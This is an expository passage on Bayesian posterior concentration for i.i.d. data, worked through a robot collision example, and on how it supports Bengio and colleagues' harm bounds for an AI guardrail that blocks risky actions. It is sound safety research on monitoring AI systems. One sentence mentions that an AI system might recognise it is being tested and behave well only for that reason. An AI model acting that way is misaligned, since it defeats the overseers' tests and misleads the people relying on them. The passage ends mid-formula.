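# Posterior concentration and harm bounds for independent, identically distributed data

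## The question and the terms it needs

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data. It starts with a list of candidate explanations and a weight for each, and every new observation moves weight towards the candidates that made that observation likely. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the explanation that describes this distribution is on the list with some starting weight, then almost all the weight ends up on that explanation. Statisticians call this posterior concentration, or posterior consistency, and have been proving versions of it since the 1940s. Researchers in AI safety have recently used it to bound the probability that an action causes harm.

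Suppose a machine is about to take an action that might hurt someone. We could calculate the probability of harm if we knew exactly how the world produces outcomes, but we don't. We have only past observations and several explanations that fit them more or less well, and those explanations may disagree widely about the risk. Can we compute, from the observations and explanations alone, an upper bound on the true probability of harm?

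One can estimate the probability of a routine harm by trying the action many times and counting how often the harm occurs. This does not work when the harm is too grave to risk or the circumstances are new. An explanation of how the world works can still give a probability in those cases, because it links what people have observed to what they have not, but the explanation may be wrong.

### Where the result comes from

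Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, sketched the approach in a February 2024 blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He worried that neural networks trained in the usual ways tend to settle on a single explanation of the data even when many others fit equally well, so they can be confident and wrong about something on which lives depend. He proposed considering every plausible explanation and refusing an action if any of them predicts that it would cause major harm. The correct explanation fits the data, so it is among the plausible ones, and if it predicts major harm, the action is refused. In practice, Bengio suggested looking for an explanation whose joint probability with harm, given the data, exceeds a threshold. That joint probability is the explanation's current weight times the chance of harm it implies, and the same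 product appears in the later theorems.

In August 2024, Bengio and six co-authors released a preprint that developed the sketch mathematically, and it was published in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves one set of bounds for independent draws from a fixed distribution and another for data that need not be independent or identically distributed. This report covers the bound for independent draws.

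The harm bounds are intended for what Bengio calls a guardrail, a check that runs while an AI system is operating. It assesses each proposed action in context, just before the system would take it, and blocks the action if the bound on harm is too high. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, the post that announced the preprint, he argues that today's safety tests are spot checks. A failed test is informative, but a passed one may mean little, because conditions after release can differ from those in the test and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

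All of this assumes that someone can calculate the weights. A co-author introduced the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, in a post with the same title as the paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The co-author expected readers to object that building such an oracle is the hard part, and agreed with them. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety.

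The word "convergent" in Bengio's first title refers to convergence in computing power. As neural networks get larger and train for longer, their estimates of the weights can approach the exact Bayesian ones without more data. The theorem for independent draws instead assumes the exact weights and describes how they change as data accumulate. With unlimited computing power but only ten observations, the weights would be exactly Bayesian and could still favour a false explanation. The programme's more recent work relies on convergence in computing power alone. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps a guardrail that withholds an output when the predicted increase in harm reaches a threshold, but its guarantee is relative to the Bayesian weights, and it leaves open whether those weights match the truth.

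### Hypotheses, weights and Bayes' rule

A small example illustrates most of the definitions. A robot can reach its goal by a fast route. Let $Z_i = 1$ if run $i$ along this route ends in a collision and $Z_i = 0$ otherwise. The robot's engineers don't know the collision rate per run, and they consider three possible values, 1%, 5% and 20%. The true rate is 5%.

A *hypothesis* is a complete probability distribution over observations. "The collision rate is 5%" is a hypothesis because it fixes the probabilities of both possible outcomes of a run, 0.05 and 0.95. "Collisions are rare" doesn't qualify because it doesn't specify those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues use the word "theory", which is why the customary symbol is $\tau$. The notation $p_\tau(z)$ means the probability that hypothesis $\tau$ assigns to the observation $z$, or the probability density if observations vary continuously.

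The *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hypotheses under consideration, all distinct as distributions. The engineers' class has three members. A class may also be infinite, but for now we require that its members can be listed one after another. The *true hypothesis*, $\tau^*$, is the member of the class that generates the data. We assume that such a member exists, which is a strong assumption for anything more complicated than a robot on a fixed route.

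Data are *i.i.d.*, short for independent and identically distributed, when every observation is drawn from the same distribution and no draw influences another. For the robot, this means that the floor does not wear down, the robot does not learn from its collisions, and nobody moves the shelves between runs. Repeated throws of a die are very nearly i.i.d., but the behaviour of an agent that changes its mind as it learns usually is not.

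Before any data arrive, each hypothesis has a *prior* weight $P(\tau)$, and the weights sum to 1. The engineers begin with 0.6 on the 1% rate, 0.3 on 5% and 0.1 on 20%. This prior is optimistic, since it gives the false 1% hypothesis twice as much weight as the true 5% one.

The *posterior* is the set of weights after the data have had their effect. For observations $z_1, \dots, z_t$, which one can abbreviate as $z_{1:t}$, Bayes' rule gives

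$$P(\tau \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{P(\tau)\, p_\tau(z_1)\, p_\tau(z_2) \cdots p_\tau(z_t)}{\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau')\, p_{\tau'}(z_1)\, p_{\tau'}(z_2) \cdots p_{\tau'}(z_t)}.$$

The numerator is the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it assigned to the observed data. Because the observations are independent, that probability is a product with one factor for each observation. The denominator is the sum of the same quantity over all hypotheses in the class, so the posterior weights also sum to 1.

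The probability that a single run ends in a collision, averaged over the prior, is $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.041$. If the run ends in a collision, the engineers divide each of the three terms by 0.041 to get the new weights. If it doesn't, they repeat the calculation with the probabilities of a clean run.

| Collision rate under the hypothesis | Prior weight | Weight after one clean run | Weight after one collision |
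|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.146 |
| 5% (true) | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.366 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.488 |

A clean run hardly changes the weights on the three hypotheses, because all three made it likely. A collision changes them a great deal, and in this case it gives the largest share to a false hypothesis, so one observation is too little evidence to rely on.

The engineers need to remember only the number of collisions, not their order, because a hypothesis with collision rate $r$ contributes the factor $r^k (1-r)^{t-k}$ after $k$ collisions in $t$ runs. Comparing two hypotheses is often easier with their *posterior odds*, the ratio of their posterior weights, because the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. The prior odds of the 20% rate against the 1% rate are 1 to 6. A collision is twenty times as probable at the 20% rate, so one collision multiplies the odds by 20 and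 brings them to 10 to 3.

### From observations to harm

A *context* $x$ describes a situation in which the machine might act, here including the proposed action. The variable $H$ equals 1 if harm occurs in that context and 0 if it does not. Each hypothesis $\tau$ implies a value for $P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau)$, its *harm probability* in that context. In the paper this value may also depend on past observations, but for the robot it doesn't. The harm probability that matters is the one under the true hypothesis, $P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*)$, which nobody can calculate directly without knowing which hypothesis is true.

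A hypothesis gives probabilities for observations, which the engineers can compare with what happens, and a probability of harm, which they may be unable to check. In the robot example, a collision is both the observation and the harm. Suppose instead that the engineers care about injuries but their log records only collisions. Each hypothesis would then also need to include a probability of injury, which the engineers could never check directly against the log. A hypothesis that predicted collisions well would gain weight, and its injury probability would become more credible as a result. Evidence about ordinary events can therefore bear on a disaster that has not yet happened, which makes it very important that the hypothesis with the good record is also right about harm.

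Suppose one hypothesis in a class is true, but we don't know which. Each hypothesis predicts every new observation, and those that predict well gain posterior weight. If the hypotheses disagree about how likely a decision is to cause harm, which of them should the decision-maker rely on?

Averaging the hypotheses' estimates of the probability of harm, weighted by how probable each hypothesis currently is, seems natural. For the robot before its first run, this average is the 4.1% computed above. It understates the true rate of 5% because the optimistic hypothesis pulls it down. The average is a reasonable best guess, but it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound. Using the highest estimate from any hypothesis would never understate the danger, because the true hypothesis is among those considered, but a single hypothesis with negligible probability could then block every action forever.

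The rule that Bengio and colleagues propose for i.i.d. data lies between these. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by its harm probability and selects the hypothesis with the largest product, called the *cautious hypothesis*. A hypothesis is therefore unlikely to be selected if either its weight or its harm probability is very small. With the engineers' prior weights, the products are 0.006 for the 1% collision rate, 0.015 for 5% and 0.020 for 20%, so before the first run the cautious hypothesis is the 20% rate. The rule then compares the full 20%, not the product, with a safety threshold.

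### The two results in words

If the data are i.i.d. and the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, however small, then with probability 1 its posterior weight tends to 1 as observations accumulate. It follows that, from some point on, the true hypothesis has more posterior weight than any other.

The harm bound builds on this. From some point on, the harm probability under the cautious hypothesis is always at least as large as the true one. To apply the rule, a person needs only the posterior weights and the harm probabilities, all of which they can in principle compute, without knowing which hypothesis is true.

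Both statements guarantee something only from some point on, and neither specifies when that point comes. This matters to anyone who wants to use the bound soon. A robot with a true collision rate of 5% has about a 36% chance of completing its first twenty runs without a collision. If that happens, the engineers' weights will be roughly 0.82 on the 1% rate and 0.18 on the true one. They will have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but they will be more confident in the wrong hypothesis than when they started.

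## Why the posterior settles on the true hypothesis

After twenty runs without a collision, the engineers assign probability 0.82 to an incorrect collision rate. More runs and Bayes' rule are enough to correct this.

Bengio and colleagues state the result that guarantees this as Proposition 3.1 of their paper. It has four conditions. The class $\mathcal{M}$ is countable, that is, finite or infinite but listable. No two members are the same distribution. The true hypothesis $\tau^*$ belongs to the class and has positive prior weight. The observations $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$ (capitals, because they are random until someone sees them) are independent draws from $\tau^*$. Under these conditions, two statements hold with probability 1:

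(a) As $t \to \infty$, the posterior tends to a point mass on the true hypothesis $\tau^*$, so $P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t}) \to 1$ and $P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t}) \to 0$ for every other $\tau$ in the class.

(b) There is a number $N$ such that, for every $t \geq N$, the true hypothesis has more posterior weight than any other.

A result that holds with probability 1 can have exceptions, but the exceptional sequences together have probability 0. For example, a robot that collides on 5% of its runs could conceivably never collide, and the engineers would then become increasingly confident in the 1% rate. The probability that the first $t$ runs are all clean is $0.95^t$, which tends to 0 as $t$ grows.

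### Finitely many rivals

For a finite class the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Take any rival $\tau$ with positive prior weight (a rival with none can never acquire any) and follow the logarithm of the posterior odds of the truth against it:

$$L_t(\tau) = \log\frac{P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t})}{P(\tau \mid Z_{1:t})} = \log\frac{P(\tau^*)}{P(\tau)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\frac{p_{\tau^*}(Z_i)}{p_\tau(Z_i)}.$$

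The first term is the prior log odds. Each observation then adds a term, which is positive if the observation was more probable under the truth than under the rival and negative if it was less probable. The observations are i.i.d., so these terms are too, and $L_t$ is a random walk. We need to know whether it drifts upwards.

Its average step is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to the rival, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

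$$D(\tau^* \| \tau) = \sum_z p_{\tau^*}(z) \log\frac{p_{\tau^*}(z)}{p_\tau(z)}.$$

The sum runs over the observations that the truth allows, and for continuous observations an integral replaces it. All logarithms here are natural.

Against the 1% rate, a collision adds $\log 5 \approx 1.609$ to the robot's walk and a clean run adds $\log(0.95/0.99) \approx -0.041$. Nineteen runs in twenty therefore move the odds slightly in the wrong direction, but one collision offsets about 39 of them. The average step is $0.05 \times 1.609 - 0.95 \times 0.0412 \approx 0.0413$. Against the 20% rate, each clean run adds 0.172, each collision subtracts 1.386, and the average step is about 0.0939.

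Both averages are positive, and this is no accident of the numbers. For any positive number $u$, $\log u \leq u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Apply this to $u = p_\tau(z)/p_{\tau^*}(z)$:

$$-D(\tau^* \| \tau) = \sum_z p_{\tau^*}(z) \log\frac{p_\tau(z)}{p_{\tau^*}(z)} \leq \sum_z p_{\tau^*}(z)\left(\frac{p_\tau(z)}{p_{\tau^*}(z)} - 1\right) = \sum_z p_\tau(z) - 1 \leq 0.$$

The last sum is at most 1, and it is less than 1 if the rival gives positive probability to observations that have probability zero under the truth. So the relative entropy is never negative. It is zero only if the ratio $u$ equals 1 at every observation that has positive probability under the truth. The rival would then give those observations the same probabilities as the truth does. These sum to 1, so the two distributions would be the same, which the second condition of the proposition excludes.

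A rival may also give probability zero to an observation that can occur, which makes its relative entropy infinite. That observation eventually occurs, and the rival's weight then falls to exactly 0 and stays there.

The strong law of large numbers completes the argument. With probability 1, the average of i.i.d. terms converges to their mean, so $L_t(\tau)/t \to D(\tau^* \| \tau) > 0$ and $L_t(\tau)$ itself grows without limit. (If the relative entropy is infinite, the law still applies, because the downward steps have a finite mean.) The posterior odds of the rival against the truth are $e^{-L_t(\tau)}$, and they tend to 0. Since the posterior weights sum to 1,

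$$P(\tau^* \mid Z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{\tau \neq \tau^*} e^{-L_t(\tau)}}.$$

With finitely many rivals, the sum in the denominator has finitely many terms that each tend to 0, so the sum tends to 0 and the truth's weight tends to 1. The prior affects only the starting height of each walk, so an optimistic prior makes the engineers wait longer but cannot change the direction of the drift. The variance of the steps affects the speed of convergence but not whether it happens.

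### Four hundred runs of the robot

Suppose the robot has collided on 20 of 400 runs. The factor for a collision rate $r$ is now $r^{20}(1-r)^{380}$. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is about −79.4 for the 5% rate, −95.9 for 1% and −117.0 for 20%. The true rate's log-likelihood is higher than the optimistic rate's by about 16.5 and higher than the pessimistic rate's by about 37.6. These gaps are 400 times the relative entropies above because the observed frequency is exactly 5%.

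The engineers exponentiate each gap and multiply by the prior odds to get the posterior odds. Against the 1% rate, $e^{16.5}$ is roughly 15 million and the prior odds of the truth were 1 to 2, so the posterior odds are about 7.4 million to 1. Against the 20% rate, $e^{37.6}$ is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ and the prior odds were 3 to 1, so the posterior odds are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ to 1.

| Collision rate under the hypothesis | Prior weight | Log-likelihood of the 400 runs | Posterior weight |
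|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | −95.9 | 0.00000013 |
| 5% (true) | 0.3 | −79.4 | 0.99999987 |
| 20% | 0.1 | −117.0 | about $2 \times 10^{-17}$ |

The prior favoured the wrong hypothesis by a factor of two, but it now has almost no influence. If the engineers had started with a thousand times more weight on the 1% rate than on the 5% rate, the odds would still be about 15,000 to 1 in favour of the true rate of 5%.

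### Why infinitely many rivals need another argument

Suppose that instead of three candidate collision rates, the engineers allow every fraction strictly between 0 and 1 and give each one some positive weight. These fractions can be listed in a sequence, so the class is countable and the proposition covers it.

The random walk argument still shows that any single false rate's weight tends to 0 with probability 1. Countably many events of probability 1 also hold jointly with probability 1, so with probability 1 every false rate's weight tends to 0. But the denominator sums these weights, and infinitely many quantities can each tend to 0 while their sum doesn't. Suppose, for example, that after $t$ observations all the weight sat on the $t$-th hypothesis in the list. Each hypothesis's weight would eventually drop to 0 for good, yet the total would always be 1, and the true hypothesis would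 end up with none of it. A proof for countable classes has to rule this out.

The example of the fractions shows that the worry is reasonable. Each run shifts the log odds towards the true rate of 5% and away from a rate of 5.1% by only about 0.00001 on average, so the engineers would need some 100,000 runs to shift them by one unit, and the class contains rates much closer to 5%. Some other rate also usually fits the log better than the true one. After $k$ collisions in $t$ runs, the rate that makes the log most probable is the observed frequency $k/t$, which is in the class unless the robot always or never collided. The true rate fits best only if this frequency is exactly 5%, as with 20 collisions in 400 runs. If the robot collides 23 times in 400 runs, a rate of 5.75% makes the log about 1.25 times as probable as the true rate does. When the number of runs is not a multiple of 20, the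 observed frequency cannot equal 5% at all. Someone who always picked the best-fitting rate would therefore approach 5% but never settle on it.

Averaging over the possible data doesn't solve the problem. One run multiplies the odds of the 20% rate against the true 5% rate by 4 if there is a collision and by $0.80/0.95$ if there isn't. The mean multiplier is $0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times (0.80/0.95) = 1$, so the mean odds stay the same however long the robot runs, even though the odds themselves tend to 0 with probability 1. The mean doesn't fall because the odds are enormous in a small share of possible logs, which become rarer as the robot keeps running.

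### Doob's argument

*Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008), a review, traces the first result on posterior consistency to Laplace. The argument for countable classes is due to Joseph Doob. He presented it at a small probability colloquium in Lyon in the summer of 1948, where he applied martingale theory first to the law of large numbers and then to statistical estimation (Locker, *Doob at Lyon*, 2009). The proceedings appeared in 1949, but Doob's printed justification was "hardly even a sketch", according to Miller (2018), whose *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* gives a full proof. For a countable class, the proof is fairly short.

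The argument begins with an imaginary experiment. We draw a hypothesis $T$ at random according to the prior weights, and $T$ then generates the i.i.d. data. Real data need not arise this way. The experiment is useful because, within it, the posterior weight of a hypothesis $\tau$ is the conditional probability that $T = \tau$ given the observations so far. This probability is also the conditional expectation of a variable that equals 1 if $T = \tau$ and 0 otherwise.

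Such a sequence of conditional expectations, each based on more data than the last, is a *martingale*. Its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its present value, because the present value already accounts for any change that could be expected on average. Before the engineers' first run, for example, the 5% rate has weight 0.300. The weight rises to 0.366 if they see a collision, which has probability 0.041 under their prior, and falls to 0.297 otherwise. The expected weight after the run is therefore $0.041 \times 0.366 + 0.959 \times 0.297 \approx 0.300$.

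A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. To see why, treat the weight as the price of a share in a fair market. A gambler buys one share when the price is at or below 0.4, sells it when the price next reaches 0.6 or more, and repeats. Each completed round earns at least 0.2. When trading stops, the gambler may still hold one share, but the loss on it is at most 0.4, because it was bought for no more than that and can't be worth less than 0. The expected gain in a fair market is zero, so 0.2 times the expected number of completed rounds is at most 0.4. The expected number of rounds is therefore at most 2, however long trading lasts, so the price has probability 0 of swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The same reasoning works for any other pair of levels, and a bounded sequence that doesn't swing forever between any two levels converges.

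So the posterior weights settle down, but they might settle on the wrong values or stay divided among several hypotheses. Paul Lévy had already identified the limit, in a result now often called Lévy's zero-one law. The weight on each hypothesis $\tau$ converges to the probability that $T = \tau$ given the entire infinite sequence of observations. We still need to work out how much an infinite sequence would reveal.

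For i.i.d. data, the infinite sequence determines the true hypothesis with probability 1. Two distinct hypotheses give different probabilities to at least one event. We choose one such event for each pair of hypotheses in the class. A countable class has only countably many pairs, so by the strong law of large numbers, with probability 1 the long-run frequency of every chosen event equals its probability under $T$. Only one hypothesis in the class can match all of those frequencies. With the three original rates, the engineers would look at the long-run proportion of collisions, which would be 1%, 5% or 20%. Given the infinite sequence, the probability that $T = \tau$ is therefore 1 for the hypothesis that generated the data and 0 for every other. By Lévy's result, these are also the limits of the posterior weights. This shows directly that the weight of the true hypothesis converges to 1,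 so weight cannot keep moving to later hypotheses in the list, as it did in the imagined example.

Miller spends most of the proof showing that the recovered hypothesis is a *measurable* function of the infinite sequence, meaning one regular enough for probabilities involving it to be defined. This takes a deep theorem for general classes, but it is easy for a countable class, because the sequences that match any one hypothesis form a measurable set and there are only countably many such sets to combine.

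The last step leaves the imaginary experiment and returns to a fixed truth. Call it a failure if the posterior does not converge to a point mass on the hypothesis that generated the data. The argument so far shows that failure has probability 0 when the truth itself is random. That probability is a weighted average over the possible truths:

$$0 = \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}} P(\tau)\, P(\text{failure} \mid \tau).$$

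A sum of nonnegative terms is zero only if every term is zero. So if $P(\tau) > 0$, the probability of failure under $\tau$ must be 0. The true hypothesis has positive prior weight by assumption, so statement (a) follows.

The proof uses countability again here, and positive prior weight for the first time. In its general form, Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for *prior-almost every* truth, meaning that the exceptions have total prior weight 0. In a countable class, no hypothesis with positive weight can be an exception. In an uncountable class, every hypothesis may have weight 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for any particular one. The general form can also guarantee very little, as Miller acknowledges. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the standard example of an agent whose prior puts all its weight on the value 0. The theorem holds for this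 agent even though the agent will never learn any other value.

### The most probable hypothesis, and when it becomes so

Statement (b) follows from (a). If the posterior weight of the true hypothesis tends to 1, there is some $N$ after which it always exceeds one half. The other hypotheses then share less than half the weight, so the true one outweighs each of them. This condition is stronger than necessary, since with many hypotheses the true one may permanently outweigh each of the others long before it has half the weight. The harm bound will use only the weaker condition that the true hypothesis outweighs each of the others.

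Picking the most probable hypothesis therefore eventually gives the right answer whenever the prior gives weight to the truth. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (Brand and Hendrey, 2019) shows that, for countable classes with countably many possible observations, this rule is consistent whenever any estimation method is, even if the data are not i.i.d. If the posterior concentrates for every hypothesis in the class, the rule succeeds with probability 1, and if it fails to concentrate for some hypothesis, no method is consistent for the whole class. Picking the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, which ignores the prior, succeeds on a narrower range of problems.

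With probability 1 there exists an $N$ as in (b), but it depends on the data, and no single $N$ works with probability 1. If the true rate is 5%, the first $n$ runs are all free of collisions with probability $0.95^n$, and the 1% rate then has more weight than the 5% rate at run $n$. At $n = 400$ that probability is only about one in a billion, but less extreme bad luck is far more common. If the 400 runs had included 10 collisions instead of 20, the 1% and 5% rates would have explained the log almost equally well, and the engineers would have ended close to where they started, with weights of about 0.66 and 0.34. A robot with a true rate of 5% has 10 or fewer collisions in 400 runs slightly less than 1% of the time.

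The engineers also cannot tell from the data that $N$ has passed, because whether the true hypothesis has taken the lead for good by run 400 depends on later runs. After 20 collisions in 400 runs, the odds are 7.4 million to 1 in favor of the 5% rate. Even then, another 384 clean runs in a row would put the 1% rate back in front. That has a probability of about three in a billion if the true rate is 5%, but the engineers cannot assume that it is, because the true rate is what they are trying to find out.

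*Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) studies the same kind of guarantee without priors. It starts from Thomas Cover's theorem about a countable list of candidate values for the mean of i.i.d. data. Cover's rule draws an interval around the average of the data so far and reports the first candidate on the list inside it, provided that this candidate isn't too far down the list. The interval shrinks, but slowly enough that from some point on it always contains the true mean. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, and the interval eventually excludes them all. A place near the top of the list acts roughly like a large prior weight. If the true mean is on the list, the rule makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1, but its user can't be sure at any fixed time that the last mistake has already happened.

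*Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) defines a stronger form of learnability, in which, for any chosen level of confidence, the learner also has a rule for deciding from the data so far when to stop. With only three collision rates, the engineers can have something like this. The expected odds of a rival hypothesis against the true one never rise, so if those odds are now 1 to 7.4 million, the probability that they ever return to even is at most about 1 in 7.4 million. If the engineers wait until one hypothesis is that far ahead of both others, they can stop with very high confidence, though never with certainty.

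For the class of all fractions, no rule can output the exact collision rate after finitely many runs and be right with probability at least 0.9, whichever fraction is true. Suppose one could. If the true rate is 5%, there is some number of runs $T$ by which the rule has output 5% with probability at least 0.8. But the probability of any event that depends only on the first $T$ runs varies continuously with the collision rate. If the true rate were instead a fraction slightly above 5%, and close enough to it, the rule would still output 5% by run $T$ with probability above 0.7, and so would be wrong with at least that probability. The posterior still settles on the exact rate in both cases, but no rule can identify when it has done so with this reliability.

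## How fast the posterior concentrates

Proposition 3.1 doesn't bound the number of runs the posterior needs to concentrate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't derive a rate, and suggest that extra assumptions about the prior and the hypothesis class would give one. For a countable class, the speed depends on how much each rival hypothesis differs from the truth and on how the prior distributes weight among the rivals.

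### A single rival

On average, each observation raises the log posterior odds of the truth against a rival by the relative entropy $D$, so after $t$ observations the odds have typically grown by a factor of about $e^{tD}$. For the robot, $D$ is 0.0413 per run against the 1% rate and 0.0939 against the 20% rate.

The engineers start with odds of 1 to 2 for the true 5% rate over the 1% rate, so the odds must grow 200-fold to reach 100 to 1. Since $\log 200 \approx 5.30$ and $5.30/0.0413 \approx 128$, the average log odds reach that level after about 128 runs. Against the 20% rate, the engineers start at 3 to 1, and the average log odds reach the same level after about 37 runs.

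Individual logs vary a lot around this average. In 128 runs the robot collides 6.4 times on average. Six collisions bring the odds to only 51 to 1, and seven bring them to 266 to 1. At run 128 the odds have reached 100 to 1 in about 46% of cases. In another 11%, the robot has collided three times or fewer, and the odds still favor the false 1% rate. If the engineers instead stop the first time the odds reach 100 to 1, the average wait is between 128 and 167 runs. It exceeds 128 because the odds rise only when there is a collision, and the last collision can carry them past the target by a factor of up to five.

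### A bound that holds after any number of runs

An average doesn't describe what happens on an unlucky log, so we want to bound the probability of getting one. Let $O_t(\tau)$ be the posterior odds of a rival $\tau$ against the truth after $t$ observations. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity with mean $m$ is at least $a$ with probability at most $m/a$. Applying this directly to the odds gives no useful bound, because their mean doesn't fall as data accumulate. The mean of their square root does fall, so we apply the inequality to the square root instead.

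Each observation $z$ multiplies the square root of the odds by $\sqrt{p_\tau(z)/p_{\tau^*}(z)}$. Under the truth, the mean of this factor is

$$\rho = \sum_z p_{\tau^*}(z)\sqrt{\frac{p_\tau(z)}{p_{\tau^*}(z)}} = \sum_z \sqrt{p_{\tau^*}(z)\,p_\tau(z)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous observations. The observations are independent, so the mean of $\sqrt{O_t(\tau)}$ is the square root of the prior odds times $\rho^t$. The odds are at least $c$ exactly when their square root is at least $\sqrt{c}$, and Markov's inequality then gives

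$$P\big(O_t(\tau) \geq c\big) \leq \sqrt{\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau^*)\,c}}\;\rho^t.$$

The Hellinger affinity $\rho$ equals 1 only if the two distributions are the same. This follows from summing the inequality $\sqrt{ab} \leq (a+b)/2$, which is an equality only if $a = b$, over all possible observations. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) use the same square-root step in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* to prove that the posterior weight far from the truth becomes exponentially small.

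Taking the square root works because it shrinks the rare, enormous odds that keep the mean from falling. A collision multiplies the odds of the 20% rate by 4 but their square root by only 2, so the average multiplier per run drops from 1 to 0.972. For the 1% rate, the average multiplier is $\rho \approx 0.9922$. After 400 runs, the probability that the posterior makes the 1% rate at least as probable as the true rate is at most $\sqrt{2} \times 0.9922^{400}$, or about 6%. The exact probability is slightly under 1%, so the bound is loose. Other powers between 0 and 1 also work. The best one for this pair of rates is about 0.44, but it lowers the multiplier only from 0.99215 to 0.99202.

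The typical odds of the 1% rate shrink like $e^{-0.0413t}$, while the bound on the probability of an unlucky log shrinks like $e^{-0.0079t}$. The first exponent is always at least twice the second, because the relative entropy is always at least $-2\log\rho$ (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2008, *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*).

The same expression also bounds the probability that the rival's odds are at least $c$ at run $t$ *or at any later run*. Whatever has happened so far, the square root of the odds is expected to fall at the next observation, and Ville's inequality extends Markov's to the whole future of such a process. Bengio and colleagues use Ville's inequality elsewhere in their paper to show that the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to lose more than a given share of its prior weight, but that result doesn't show how fast the posterior concentrates.

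With $c = 1$, we can now estimate the number $N$ in Proposition 3.1, the point from which the true hypothesis leads for good. If the true rate is 5%, the probability that a rival is level or ahead at run $t$ or later is at most

$$\sqrt{2} \times 0.9922^t + \sqrt{1/3} \times 0.9718^t,$$

which drops below 1% at run 629. The engineers don't know that 5% is the true rate, but they can repeat the calculation for the other two candidates, and it gives 541 runs if the truth is 1% and 181 if it is 20%. So if one of their three rates is correct, the probability is at least 99% that the correct one is permanently in the lead from run 629, and the engineers can work this out before the robot has moved.

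### Rivals that crowd around the truth

Adding one hypothesis can greatly increase the number of runs needed. If the engineers' list also included a collision rate of 5.1%, with the same prior weight as the true 5%, reaching 100 to 1 odds against it would take about 440,000 runs on average. In a finite class, the false hypothesis closest to the truth determines how fast the posterior concentrates. An infinite class may not have a closest false hypothesis.

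Bengio and colleagues remark that if the steps of all the random walks have variances with a common finite bound, the central limit theorem would give guarantees on the rate. This is right for any single rival, because after $t$ observations the log odds lie within a few multiples of $\sqrt{t}$ of $tD$, and $tD$ eventually dominates. But how soon it dominates depends on $D$, and a bound on the variances does not keep $D$ away from zero.

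For an example of what can go wrong, suppose a coin is fair and its rivals are coins that land heads with probability $1/2 + 1/k$ for $k = 3, 4, 5, \dots$. The fair coin has half the prior weight, and the rivals share the other half in proportion to $1/k^2$. The variances are bounded by 0.65 and shrink as $k$ grows. However, the relative entropy of the fair coin with respect to rival $k$ is only about $2/k^2$, so it takes on the order of $k^2$ tosses to reduce that rival's odds noticeably. After any number of tosses, the odds of some rivals have barely changed.

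To find how much weight these rivals hold together, suppose that exactly half of $t$ tosses came up heads. The odds of rival $k$ against the fair coin have then shrunk by a factor of about $e^{-2t/k^2}$. After many tosses, almost all the rivals' remaining weight is on those with large $k$. Writing $\varepsilon = 1/k$, we can then approximate the sum of the rivals' odds by an integral, because for large $k$ the factor $1/k^2$ is very close to $1/(k(k+1))$, the spacing between neighbouring values of $\varepsilon$:

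$$\sum_{k \geq 3} \frac{2.53}{k^2}\, e^{-2t/k^2} \approx 2.53\int_0^\infty e^{-2t\varepsilon^2}\,d\varepsilon \approx \frac{1.59}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

The constant 2.53 makes the rivals' prior weights add up to one half. All the rivals give heads a probability above one half, so their posterior weight is larger when the log has more heads. The median log has exactly half heads, so at least half of the time the rivals' posterior weight is at least as large as it is for that log.

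The table gives the total weight on the rivals in the median case. The last column differs only in its prior, where the rival weights halve from each $k$ to the next.

| Tosses | Rival weights proportional to $1/k^2$ | Rival weights proportional to $2^{-k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6% | 0.33% |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | about $10^{-16}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | about $10^{-79}$ |

With the $1/k^2$ prior, a hundred times more data reduces the weight on the rivals by a factor of ten. With the prior whose weights halve, the weight on the rivals falls much faster, roughly like $e^{-1.9\,t^{1/3}}$, but this is still slower than exponential decay. The remark about variances therefore needs the further assumption of a gap, meaning a positive number that the relative entropy of every rival exceeds.

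The slow column is less alarming than it looks if the only concern is the coin, because after 10,000 tosses about two thirds of the remaining rival weight is on coins whose chance of heads is within half a percentage point of 50%. In the median case, the fair coin also outweighs each individual rival throughout, which is the comparison in statement (b) of Proposition 3.1.

### What the tail of the prior does

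The square-root bound extends to all the rivals together, because the square root of a sum is never larger than the sum of the square roots. The probability that the rivals' total odds against the truth are at least $c$ at time $t$ or later is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\sum_{\tau \neq \tau^*}\sqrt{\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau^*)}}\;\rho_\tau^{\,t},$$

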